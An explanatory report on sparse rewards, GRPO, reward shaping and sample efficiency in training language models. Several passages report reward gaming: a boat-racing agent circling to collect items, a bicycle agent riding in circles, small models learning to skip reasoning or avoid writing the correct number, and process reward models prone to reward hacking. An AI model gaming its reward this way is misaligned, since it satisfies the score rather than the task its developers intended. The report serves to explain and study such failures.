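# Sparse rewards, reward design and sample efficiency in reinforcement learning for complex cognitive tasks

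## What a reward is, and why a rare one teaches slowly

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error, without being shown the right action. The system tries something and receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well the attempt went. A training algorithm then adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The method has produced strong players of backgammon and Go, and since 2022 it has become a standard stage in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Its long-standing weakness is that it learns slowly when rewards are rare. This matters most on hard cognitive tasks such as proofs, software repair and research, where most attempts fail and a failed attempt may earn nothing.

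### The vocabulary in one example

A robot in a maze meets 20 junctions and turns left or right at each. One sequence of turns leads to a charging station, and every other sequence leads to a dead end after the twentieth turn.

The state is the information the robot uses to make its next decision, here the turns it has made so far. An action is a single turn. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and is now usually a neural network. An episode, or rollout, is one complete run through the maze. The robot receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the charger and 0 at every other moment. A reward like this, which is zero except on rare successes, is called sparse.

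The return adds up the rewards from a given moment onward, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the later ones:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A perfect run receives its single reward on the twentieth step, so its return from the first junction is γ¹⁹, which is 0.83 if γ is 0.99 and 0.14 if γ is 0.9. Discounting favours short routes, and it keeps the return finite in tasks that never end. Together, the states, actions, transitions, rewards and discount form a Markov decision process.

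*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, applies the same terms to a language model writing a solution. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far. The action is the next token, a word or a piece of one, and the new state is the old text with that token added. The model is the policy, and a full response is an episode. The reward is typically zero until the response ends. Then a program may check whether the final answer matches the known one, or whether the code passes its tests. A reward based on such an automatic check is called verifiable. Almost everyone sets γ to 1 here, so the return at every token of a response equals the final reward.

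When the model works as an agent, using tools or browsing the web, it is more natural to treat a whole turn as one action. The environment responds to each action, not always predictably, and part of its state stays hidden. Episodes also become very long, and a whole episode may end in a single bit of feedback. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) gives lengths of about 500 tokens for a school-level maths problem and more than 30,000 for a hard competition problem, while agent episodes routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000.

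### Exploration, credit assignment and specification

A reward curve that stays flat can have quite different causes, and people often run them together.

Exploration is the problem of finding a first success. For example, a robot that has never reached the charger has no evidence that the charger exists.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions caused the result. The maze is an easy case because a successful run contains 20 correct turns and nothing else. A successful proof may include a useless detour, or two errors that cancel, and a final reward of 1 reinforces these along with the step that made the proof succeed. Similarly, Zhang notes that when one wrong tool call at turn 3 makes a run fail, dozens of sound actions that followed it can receive the same penalty.

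Specification is the problem of writing a reward that matches what its designer wants. Yang and colleagues describe a well-known program that earned points in a boat-racing game both for winning and for picking up items. It circled a small area, kept collecting the same items, and never finished the race. The fault was in the scoring, not in exploration or credit assignment.

Fixing one of these problems can leave the others untouched or make them worse. Rewarding intermediate steps may help a learner find its first success, but each added reward is one more thing the designer can get wrong. It also isn't always obvious which problem is present. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's manual, includes the code that extracts the answer from the model's text among the first things to check when the reward is stuck at zero. If that code can't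 read a correct answer, the specification bug produces the same zero reward as an exploration failure.

### The arithmetic of a rare reward

Suppose the robot starts with no knowledge and flips a coin at each junction. Its chance of taking the one right path is (1/2)²⁰, or one in 1,048,576. It will need that many episodes on average to succeed once, and about 3.1 million to have a 95% chance of at least one success. Each extra junction doubles both figures.

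Researchers use a similar, formally defined maze called DeepSea as a standard test. Only one sequence of H two-way actions reaches the reward. *Delightful Exploration* (2026) reports that under the most common exploration rule, which follows the current best guess and occasionally acts at random, the number of episodes the learner needs grows at least in proportion to 2 to the power H. Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, explain why this rule is inefficient. Its random actions take no account of what the learner is uncertain about, so the learner keeps retrying actions that it already has good reason to dismiss. It also doesn't plan several steps ahead to reach a place where it would learn something.

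Pre-training on text does much of the exploring in advance, so a language model starts with better odds than a coin flip at each junction. This greatly raises its chance of success. A policy that picks correctly 70% of the time at each of the 20 junctions succeeds about once in 1,250 episodes. At 90% it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 95% about 36%. But the success rate still falls exponentially as junctions are added. Yang and colleagues find the same pattern in reasoning generally, where the chance of sampling a correct solution decays exponentially with the length of the chain. The maze overstates the problem somewhat, since most real problems have more than one solution and a solver can notice a mistake and go back. Even so, if a task is long enough, most of the computing budget will go into failed attempts.

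### From a score to an update

How does a score change a policy? The most direct route is the policy gradient. Write π(a | s) for the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, and let θ stand for the adjustable numbers inside the network. The direction in which to move θ so that the expected return J rises is

∇J(θ) = average over episodes of Σₜ Gₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in which to change θ to make the chosen action more likely. The formula multiplies this term by the return that followed the action and sums the results, so actions followed by a high return are reinforced more strongly. If the only reward is a 0 or 1 at the end of the episode and there is no discounting, Gₜ equals that final reward for every action. A failed episode then adds nothing to the sum, while a successful one reinforces every action it contains, including unnecessary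 ones.

In practice this estimate is very noisy. To reduce the noise, researchers usually subtract a baseline from the reward and train on the difference, called the advantage. The baseline is an estimate of how well the policy normally does from that position, so training makes an action more likely only if the result was better than expected. Proximal Policy Optimization, the older standard method for language models, trains a second network, comparable in size to the policy, to predict the baseline.

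*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, which dispenses with the second network. One training step goes as follows.

1. Take a problem and let the current policy write a group of G separate solutions to it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model, gives G as 16, with 32 problems in each step.
2. Score every solution, giving rewards r₁ to r_G.
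3. Compute the mean and the standard deviation of those G rewards.
4. Give each solution the advantage Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation, and attach that same number to every token in the solution.
5. Raise the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lower it for the rest. A clip removes the incentive to push a token's probability far beyond its old value in one step.

If one solution in 16 is correct, the mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the correct solution gets an advantage of 3.87 and each wrong one gets −0.26. With eight correct out of 16, the advantages are +1 and −1. A correct solution therefore counts for more when it is rare. All 16 attempts are at the same problem, so its difficulty cancels out of the comparison.

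### When every rollout fails

If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the problem. The standard deviation is also 0, but *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows the usual safeguard, a small constant in the denominator, which makes the result 0 rather than 0 divided by 0. Giving wrong answers a reward of −1 instead of 0 makes no difference, because subtracting the group's mean still leaves 0.

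If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the pass rate, then all G attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G. *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates this as 18.5% for a 10% pass rate and groups of 16. Hard problems typically have lower pass rates, which make the probability far higher.

| Pass rate of one attempt | All 16 attempts fail | All 64 attempts fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 94% |
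| 0.5% | 92% | 73% |
| 1% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% | 44% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.1% |

So at a pass rate of 0.5%, roughly 92 in every 100 groups produce no learning signal, even though the model has written out all 16 solutions in each. Writing those solutions is the slow part of training. In one experiment with a text-based household game, *Selective Rollout* (2026) reported that generating rollouts took about 95% of the training time.

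*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) uses the term "dead zone" for problems that a group almost never solves. On the paper's hard set of problems, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35%, even with 16 attempts each. Verma describes a run that learned nothing from the start, with the reward at 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was entirely beyond the model. Many zero-reward steps do not always mean that a run is failing, however. While a 32-billion-parameter model was training on competition maths, 70% of steps showed zero reward and Verma nearly stopped the run, but the model was learning steadily from the remaining steps.

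A group in which every rollout succeeds also gives no signal. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports a run on MATH, a set of competition problems, with groups of 8. In 58.8% of 16,882 training steps, the rewards within a group were all equal, and the share rose from 53.6% early on to 61.8% late. That figure combines problems the model could not do with problems it had mastered, and the rise may well come from the mastered ones. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports the failures separately. Across saved versions of its models, the share of problems on which every rollout failed correlated strongly with worse performance (r = −0.86). This is weak evidence of causation, because a weaker model fails more problems whatever the training algorithm.

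The zero advantage comes partly from GRPO, not from sparse rewards alone. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) replaces the group mean with a fixed reference, so that a correct solution gets +1 and a wrong one −1 regardless of the other attempts in the group. An all-wrong group then lowers the probability of every attempt in it. The paper proves that, on average, this small update raises the chance that at least one of G attempts will succeed. But the update is proportional to the gradient of the pass rate, which is the pass rate multiplied by the average direction of the successful rollouts, so it is very small when the pass rate is near zero. In the maze, discouraging one wrong path leaves 1,048,574 other wrong paths, and nearly all the freed probability goes to them.

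### The KL penalty

Most versions of GRPO include one further term, which charges the policy for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. The quantity to maximise becomes

J(θ) = average of (reward − β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)))

where x is the problem, y is a solution sampled from the policy, π_ref is the reference model and β sets the price. The average of that logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, hence the name KL penalty. It is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it grows as the policy concentrates on text that the reference model thought unlikely. The original purpose was to stop a policy from wandering into regions where a learned reward model gives inflated scores.

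The KL penalty has shrunk as automatic checks have replaced learned scores. *DeepSeekMath* set β at 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001 and also replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. *DAPO* (2025), an openly published training system built on GRPO, drops the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it began. Where the penalty remains, if every advantage in a step is zero, as can happen on sparse tasks, the KL term is all that is left in the update, and it can only pull the policy back towards the reference. Verma warns that it can also keep the reported loss changing while the model learns nothing from its rewards.

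### What "sample efficient" means

Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. People measure that experience in at least three different units.

An episode is one complete attempt. Episodes are the natural unit when the main expense is judging the result, as when an expert must grade each proof. An environment step is a single interaction, such as a robot's movement or an agent's tool call. Steps matter most when interaction is slow or risky. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations or, more loosely, the hours on a given set of machines. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises reporting all the relevant budgets, because a method can use fewer steps and still take longer.

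One reason they disagree is that a learner can do more computation on the data it already has. A model-based method learns a simulator of its surroundings and practises inside it, which reduces real interaction but takes a great deal of computing. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared such a method, Newt, with MR.Q, which does no simulated practice. Both had 10 million environment steps, and MR.Q reached high scores in much less wall-clock time. A simpler form of the same trade-off arises when a learner makes more updates per step of fresh experience. In *MATCHA* (2026), which concerns teams of learning agents, more updates improved sample efficiency up to a point but lengthened training, and the lower settings did slightly better when measured by wall-clock time.

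In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1 billion parameters on grade-school maths, using a group size of either 5 or 64 rollouts per problem. The model learned much faster per problem seen with 64 rollouts. For the same amount of computation, it did better early in training with 5, and this advantage was clearest on problems that the starting model solved at most 8 times in 64. Both settings ended at similar accuracy.

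This is consistent with the table above, where larger groups fail less often, because a larger group also uses more rollouts. At a pass rate of 0.5%, a group of 64 contains a success 27% of the time. Splitting the same 64 rollouts into groups of 5 yields about 0.32 useful groups on average, which is slightly better. A larger group is more likely to contain a success on a given problem, but it doesn't reduce the number of rollouts needed per success.

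*DAPO* shows the opposite trade-off. It discards problems on which the rollouts all succeeded or all failed, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of problems with mixed results. This requires more rollouts per step, but the model reached the same performance in fewer steps and less time. Adding the filter raised accuracy on a 2024 American maths competition from 42% to 50%. The filter only skips the problems on which every rollout failed and doesn't teach the model to solve them.

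### Where the views part

Researchers disagree about what to do next. Some would keep only the final reward and rely on strong starting models and a lot of computing. Others reward intermediate steps, in some cases through potential-based shaping, a form of extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged. A third group thinks a reward of 0 or 1 carries too little information and would use a teacher model or written feedback to supply more. Others regard exploration as the real bottleneck, and still others would split long tasks into levels to shorten each sequence of decisions. For essays and research reports, where no program can check the result, researchers usually propose having another model judge the work.

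Much depends on a few factual questions. How much can a learner get from a single success or failure? Does training on rewards create new abilities, or make a model more reliable at what it could already sometimes do? Does a reward stay accurate once a model has trained hard against it? If some mistakes are too harmful to make even once, how much slower is learning under a constrained Markov decision process, in which the learner must also keep a separate measure of harm below a fixed limit?

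## The view that a simple final reward is enough

The simplest response to a rare reward is to keep it and instead start from a stronger model, collect more tasks and run far more attempts. People who hold this view accept that a model learns slowly from a single check at the end of an episode. They keep the check because they only need to be able to recognise a good solution, without knowing in advance how to reach it.

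### The general argument

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) presents the broadest version of this view. Its hypothesis is that an agent could acquire perception, language, social skill and the other abilities associated with intelligence just by maximising reward in a rich enough environment. The paper argues that these abilities don't need the separate objectives researchers usually give them, because even a trivial goal becomes demanding in a complex world. For example, an agent that earns +1 for every round pebble it collects would have to recognise pebbles and learn how tides move them, and it might eventually collect more by persuading people to help or by founding a company.

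The main example for this view is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. Earlier Go researchers had worked separately on openings, shape, tactics and endgames. AlphaZero's reward was 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. From this reward alone it learned all of these skills, including openings that were new to human players.

Go, however, is an easier case for learning from a final reward than it looks. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so one side won each game and about half its attempts at winning succeeded, however weak it was. The reward came late but was never rare. Theorem proving has no equally weak opponent to beat, so a weak prover may rarely earn any reward.

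The paper also claims less than its title suggests. Its hypothesis concerns how much an agent can learn from pursuing one goal, not how rarely feedback can arrive. According to the paper, on long streams of experience, "without intermediate feedback, learning is not possible", and it offers no guarantee of sample efficiency. The paper also argues that even if a reward signal seems too poor to learn from, an agent can build richer signals from it. One such signal is a value function V(s), a learned estimate of the expected return from state s. After each step, the learner moves V(s) towards r + γV(s′), the reward it has just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state s′. In the maze of 20 junctions, a robot that had reached the charger once would raise its estimate for the last junction, then on later visits for the one before it, and so on back to the entrance. Later runs would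 get feedback at every junction, but this process can't start until the robot has reached the charger for the first time.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, applied the argument to language models. In much of these models' training, an expert judges an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton think this limits what the models can learn, because they can't discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. They propose basing rewards on consequences instead, such as exam results for a tutoring system or measured strength for a new material. Their best evidence is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes proofs in a formal language, where a program accepts or rejects each one. It started from about 100,000 human proofs, generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International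 Mathematical Olympiad.

Some proponents of this view don't insist on one fixed reward signal. If a user asks to get fitter, a learned reward function could combine heart rate, sleep and step counts, then adjust how it combines them based on the user's feedback. This makes a badly specified reward easier to fix, but the reward is no longer very simple.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025 DeepSeek published the experiment that did most to spread this view among people who train language models. The company made DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying GRPO to a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, without first fine-tuning it on worked examples of reasoning.

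*DeepSeek-R1* describes a reward computed entirely by fixed rules. The model received a reward for a correct maths answer in a set format, such as a box, or for code that passed its tests. It received a further reward for placing its reasoning between a pair of tags, separate from the answer, but no rule scored the reasoning itself.

The model's average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, or 77.9% in the version of the paper that *Nature* published that September. Taking the most common of many answers to each question raised the score to 86.7%. The model's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to check and revise its earlier steps, although it was not directly rewarded for this. Its responses also mixed languages and were hard to read.

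Partly for that reason, R1, the model that DeepSeek released for general use, was trained in more stages. Lambert's (2026) lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* lists them. The model first imitated worked reasoning, then trained on rewards, then imitated a filtered selection of its own outputs, and finally trained on rewards again. In the last stage, DeepSeek used learned reward models for general requests that no rule could check.

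DeepSeek had also tried process rewards, and gave three reasons for dropping them. In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels were unreliable and human labelling doesn't scale. A learned model that scores steps is prone to reward hacking, and retraining it takes computing power and complicates the system. The team found such models useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search, but not useful enough in large-scale training to justify the overhead. It published no measurements for this comparison, so its account is weak evidence against process rewards in general.

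### The coverage principle

R1-Zero's starting score of 15.6% matters as much as its final score. If every problem had that pass rate, all 16 attempts in a group would fail only about 7% of the time. Real problem sets mix easy and impossible items, so the true share of groups with no correct attempt was probably higher, but some attempts still earned the final reward from the first step.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, made this condition precise. Let π be the pretrained model and π* an ideal policy that writes good solutions. Draw a problem x at random and a solution y from π*. For any threshold N, the coverage profile is

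Cov_N = probability that π*(y | x) / π(y | x) ≥ N

Coverage is measured here by the share of good solutions to which the pretrained model gives a probability at least N times smaller than the ideal policy does. When this share is small, around N samples per problem will usually turn up a good solution, but when it is large, that many samples will miss most of the good solutions. The paper shows that coverage decides whether methods such as best-of-N, which samples many answers and keeps the best, can succeed, and that the ordinary pretraining loss can be a poor guide to coverage.

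Two models can have the same average loss on correct solutions but differ in whether reward training can improve them. Suppose each problem has exactly one correct solution. Model A gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000 on every problem. Model B gives it a probability of 1 on 90% of problems and 1 in 10³⁰ on the rest. Both have an average loss of 6.9. Reward training can improve model A, given a few thousand attempts per problem. It can't improve model B, which already solves 90% of the problems every time and has practically no chance of a first success on the others.

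### Mid-training

Laboratories now work on coverage directly through mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and reward training in which the model continues to predict text, but from selected data. Lambert describes this data as the highest-quality web text plus worked reasoning traces, and calls it crucial to scaling reinforcement learning well. Because the model learns from every token of a worked solution, it can improve on steps it would almost never have produced in sequence by itself. In the maze, imitation could make each correct turn more likely, and so raise the success rate many times over without any reward.

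In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model's initial habits affect what it gains from reward training. They gave two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, identical reward training on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to hit a target. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Before the training, Qwen already tended to check its work and backtrack. When the researchers continued Llama's pretraining on mathematical text selected for such habits, its later progress matched Qwen's. Priming Llama with examples that showed the habits but reached wrong answers worked about as well as priming it with correct ones. Llama had therefore lacked search habits more than knowledge of the answers.

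Lambert doubts that a true base model, with minimal ability to reason step by step, still exists. If he is right, an experiment that starts from a "base" model today uses a model that has already learned a good deal by imitation. This complicates claims about what a reward alone achieves, and contributes to the dispute over whether reward training adds new abilities.

### Where the computing budget goes

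R1's reward training was a small addition to a large pretraining run. Lambert compares three models by GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour).

| Model | Pretraining | Reward training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 5% |
| Beam, October 2026 | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | more than 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | about 0.11 million (estimate) | about 0.44 million | about 4 times (estimate) |

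The figures for Beam, a model from the American company Reflection AI, are the number of processors multiplied by the time they ran. Pretraining used 6,144 processors for just under four weeks, and reward training then used 10,500 for four weeks. The pretraining figure is an upper limit, so the ratio of reward training to pretraining is a minimum. The numbers for Inkling 2 Small are the least certain, because its developer, Thinking Machines Lab, gave the length of pretraining but not the number of processors, which Lambert estimates at about 1,500. GPU-hours also somewhat overstate reward training's share of the computation, because much of that training is spent generating rollouts, which uses less of a processor's arithmetic capacity.

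The developers' accounts support the same conclusion. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, reports more than 100 million rollouts for Beam in those four weeks, which works out to roughly four GPU-minutes each. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) credits part of the model's improvement to one large, unified reinforcement learning run that included hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. The first Inkling had already used more than 30 million rollouts, according to Raschka, and they took up most of its computing after pretraining.

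The research firm SemiAnalysis once wrote that spending on reinforcement learning was generally small compared with pretraining, and asked what was stopping it from catching up. In a later chart from the firm, which Lambert reproduces, pretraining falls from 67% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing at the start of 2024 to 7% at the end of 2026, while reinforcement learning and other post-training rise from 5% to 55%. The figures for the later quarters are estimates.

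All this money is a bet on reward training, but only partly on simple rewards. For many coding tasks, Thinking Machines Lab supplemented unit tests with an AI agent that graded how the model approached the problem. Reflection penalized Beam for unnecessary tokens. Reflection's chief technology officer, Ioannis Antonoglou, told Marshall that a team that penalizes tokens naively gets a model that learns not to solve the task at all.

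For example, suppose a solved task earns a reward of 1 and a full attempt incurs a token penalty of 0.1. At a 5% pass rate, trying earns 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05 on average, while giving up at once earns roughly 0. Trying is better only when the pass rate exceeds 10%. Antonoglou's remedy was a very large amount of reinforcement learning, which he said lets a model both solve the task and stay brief.

The largest budget in the table also did not produce the best model. PyTorchKR's *Reflection AI, 활성 23B로 추론 연산을 줄인 501B 오픈 웨이트 모델 Beam* (2026), a Korean developer forum's summary of the launch, notes that Beam trailed the similarly sized DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on seven of nine benchmarks in Reflection's own comparison. Reflection markets Beam for its efficiency, so these results are not quite a failure by the company's own standard.

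### Predictable gains, and a ceiling

Spending on this scale makes more sense if the returns are predictable. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out whether they are. They trained models on maths problems with verifiable rewards, measured the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems, and fitted an S-shaped curve to it:

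R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute that yields half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. When B is 1, using ten times C_mid yields 91% of the possible gain, and more compute can add at most the remaining 9%.

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extrapolated it to 100,000, and the later measurements fell close to the extrapolation. Many of the details that practitioners debate, such as how to normalise advantages or order the problems, mostly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling and had little effect on the ceiling itself.

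Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision did raise the performance ceiling, from 0.52 to 0.61, because the rollout and training software had been computing different probabilities for the same tokens. Allowing longer responses also raised it. A much larger model had a far higher ceiling and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reward-training compute.

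For people who favour a simple final reward, this is the best evidence that it scales. They can also use it to decide when to stop training, since a model near its ceiling needs a change of model or method rather than a longer run. However, the held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the forecasts may not hold for a different kind of task. According to PyTorchKR, Reflection reports that Beam's performance kept rising with more computing, but this would also happen if the model had a ceiling it had not yet reached.

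### Tasks with no first success

None of this helps with a task that the model never solves. Verma ran into this problem when training a 14-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs. After several attempts to stop training from collapsing, the run was stable, but the model was still not learning because it could not fix bugs that span a whole code repository. Verma then turned to a stronger teacher model for it to learn from.

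Even a rollout budget like Beam's does not make up for a lack of coverage. Lambert puts the number of training environments in current large runs at about a million. Spread evenly over a million tasks, 100 million rollouts come to 100 per task. The model needs a pass rate of about 3% to have a 95% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. With a pass rate of one in 10,000, it would succeed at least once on only about 1% of such tasks.

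The better reply is that tasks vary in difficulty and skill carries over from one to the next. A model trains on problems it solves 5% or 20% of the time, and as it improves, it starts to solve some of the problems it used to fail. The trainer's effort then goes into supplying tasks of the right difficulty. Lambert says that at the frontier the learning signal comes mostly from data engineering.

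The easier tasks can sometimes be generated automatically. According to Google DeepMind's 2024 announcement of AlphaProof, the system generated variations of the contest problems during the Olympiad itself and trained on its proofs of them until it could prove the originals. This worked because a formal checker can check a proof of any variation without human effort. The reply is much weaker for a broken code repository or an open research question, which may not have easier versions that anyone can generate and check. Advocates of guided exploration start from these cases.

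### Sutton's objection to the starting point

Richard Sutton co-wrote both general statements of this view, but he rejects the pretrained language models that its current success depends on. He thinks language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sequoia Capital's page for a podcast interview. Sutton and Javed, co-founders of the company Oak Lab, also call synthetic data "a big mistake". They think the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting itself from its own experience.

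*Reward is enough* had already made the related point that a large collection of recordings of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show anyone how to build a nut harvester. Similarly, a pretrained model produces solutions resembling what people have already written often enough for reinforcement learning to build on them, but it may very rarely produce solutions that would count as discoveries.

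David Silver has taken the same approach. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, in which Huang and Lin announce their firm's investment in his new laboratory, describes a system meant to discover all its knowledge through experience, with no pretraining. This is an investor's account of an aim, not a result. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that strong priors from human data have reduced the need to explore. A learner without those priors, like the robot flipping coins at every junction, needs another source of early successes, which self-play provided in Go.

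## The view that intermediate steps should be rewarded

If a robot is rewarded only for reaching its goal, one that takes 19 correct turns and misses the last gets the same reward as one that goes wrong at the first junction. People who favour intermediate rewards think this discards most of the information in a failed attempt. They would give partial credit so that a learner can improve before it first succeeds. However, the learner may then pursue the partial credit instead of the goal.

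### Bonuses that backfire

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. The agent rarely reached the goal by chance, so they added a reward for riding towards it, but no penalty for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles near its starting point. It earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

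Language models can fail in a similar way. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, had one model write 50 small scoring programs. They then used each program in a short GRPO run that trained a 3-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths. Each program's score was added to three fixed rewards for correct answers and correct formatting. With the fixed rewards alone, the model answered 43.8% of test questions correctly.

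One program gave 5 extra points for a correct answer with at most 30 words of reasoning, and fewer if the reasoning was longer. Accuracy fell to 3.0%, because the model wrote almost no reasoning and then guessed. Another took away a point whenever the correct answer appeared in the reasoning. The model learned to avoid writing the right number, and accuracy fell to 5.5%. A third favoured reasoning of 100 to 400 characters. This cut harder derivations short, and accuracy fell to 9.4%.

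Ahmadi and colleagues blame harsh penalties that ignore whether the answer is correct. That explains the second and third failures better than the first, since the bonus for brevity went only to correct answers. Other programs helped a great deal. The best one, which gave up to 3 points for the number of lines in the reasoning, raised accuracy to 64.9%. The researchers ranked the programs by their scores on the test questions, so this figure is probably somewhat too high. Few people would have guessed from reading the programs that counting lines would help and that rewarding short correct answers would fail badly.

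### Potential-based shaping

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form of bonus that can't change which policy is best. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number for each state that says how promising it looks. Whenever the learner moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward on top of the ordinary one:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see why this is safe, add up the discounted bonuses over an episode of T steps:

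(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the designer sets Φ to 0 wherever an episode can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. No action can change this number, because the learner is already in s₀ when it starts. All policies therefore gain or lose the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. The same cancellation happens when starting from any later state, so the best action in each state also stays the same.

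For example, a robot starts in one corner of a 3-by-3 grid, and its charger is in the opposite corner, four steps away. Reaching the charger earns 1, γ is 0.9, and Φ is minus the number of steps left. A step from distance 4 to distance 3 then earns 0.9 × (−3) + 4 = 1.3, and a step back from 3 to 4 earns −0.6. The table compares this with the kind of bonus that misled the bicycle agent, which gives +1 for each step closer and nothing for a step away.

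| Behaviour | Charger reward only | With +1 per step closer | With potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the charger, 4 steps | 0.73 | 4.17 | 4.73 |
| One step forward, one back, then straight there | 0.59 | 4.38 | 4.59 |
| Forward and back forever | 0 | 5.26 | 4.00 |

The simple bonus reverses the ranking of the three behaviours, so going back and forth forever becomes the best plan. The potential-based bonus adds 4 to each return, so the gaps between them stay the same.

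Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any bonus without this form changes the best policy in at least one environment. A designer who knows the environment well may still be able to use such a bonus without changing the best policy, but has no general guarantee.

### Shaping and learning speed

The theorem covers what a learner should end up doing and doesn't address how quickly it learns this. Learning becomes very easy if Φ equals the true value of each state under the best policy. The reward then already includes the value of what follows, so the best action in every state earns exactly 0 on average and every worse action earns less. The learner can therefore pick the best action without looking ahead.

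A poor potential can slow learning. Suppose the robot is in a maze and Φ is minus the straight-line distance to the charger. This potential draws the robot into a dead end near the charger. Eric Wiewiora proved in 2003 that, for learners that store a value for each action, potential-based bonuses have the same effect as using Φ as the initial value estimates. So the robot has to visit the dead end often enough to correct its initial overestimate. It can still find the best route eventually, but perhaps later than it would without shaping.

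Abhishek Gupta and colleagues put bounds on the gain in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (2022). They assume that the designer has an estimate Ṽ of the best achievable value V* that is right to within a factor β:

Ṽ(s) ≤ V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s)

Their algorithm explores by assuming that rarely tried actions are better than they have looked so far, but it caps their assumed value at βṼ. It can therefore stop exploring states early if they could not be part of a good route, and the main term in the bound depends only on the number of states that remain. The reduction is large when β is close to 1 and most states are clearly bad, and it disappears when β is large. Errors in the estimate can do more harm here than in potential-based shaping. If Ṽ is far too low somewhere on the best route, the cap can stop the algorithm from exploring that route.

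Potential-based bonuses have a further limitation in language model training. If γ = 1 and a policy gradient credits each action with all the rewards that follow it, the bonuses change the return from step t from Gₜ to Gₜ − Φ(sₜ). This only subtracts a baseline, which can reduce noise but doesn't change the average direction of the update. If every attempt fails, Gₜ is 0, and the shaped return from a given state is the same whatever the policy does next. GRPO and similar methods usually score complete responses instead. All 16 attempts in a group then receive the same total bonus, which GRPO removes completely when it subtracts the mean.

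Partial credit can therefore help such a learner only if the learner keeps some of it when the attempt fails, or if each step is credited only with its own bonus. The automatic guarantee is lost in either case. The newer methods for language models all take one of these two approaches.

### Where step scores come from

A designer can count the steps left to the goal in a grid but not in a half-finished proof, so researchers train a second model, called a process reward model, to score each step of a solution.

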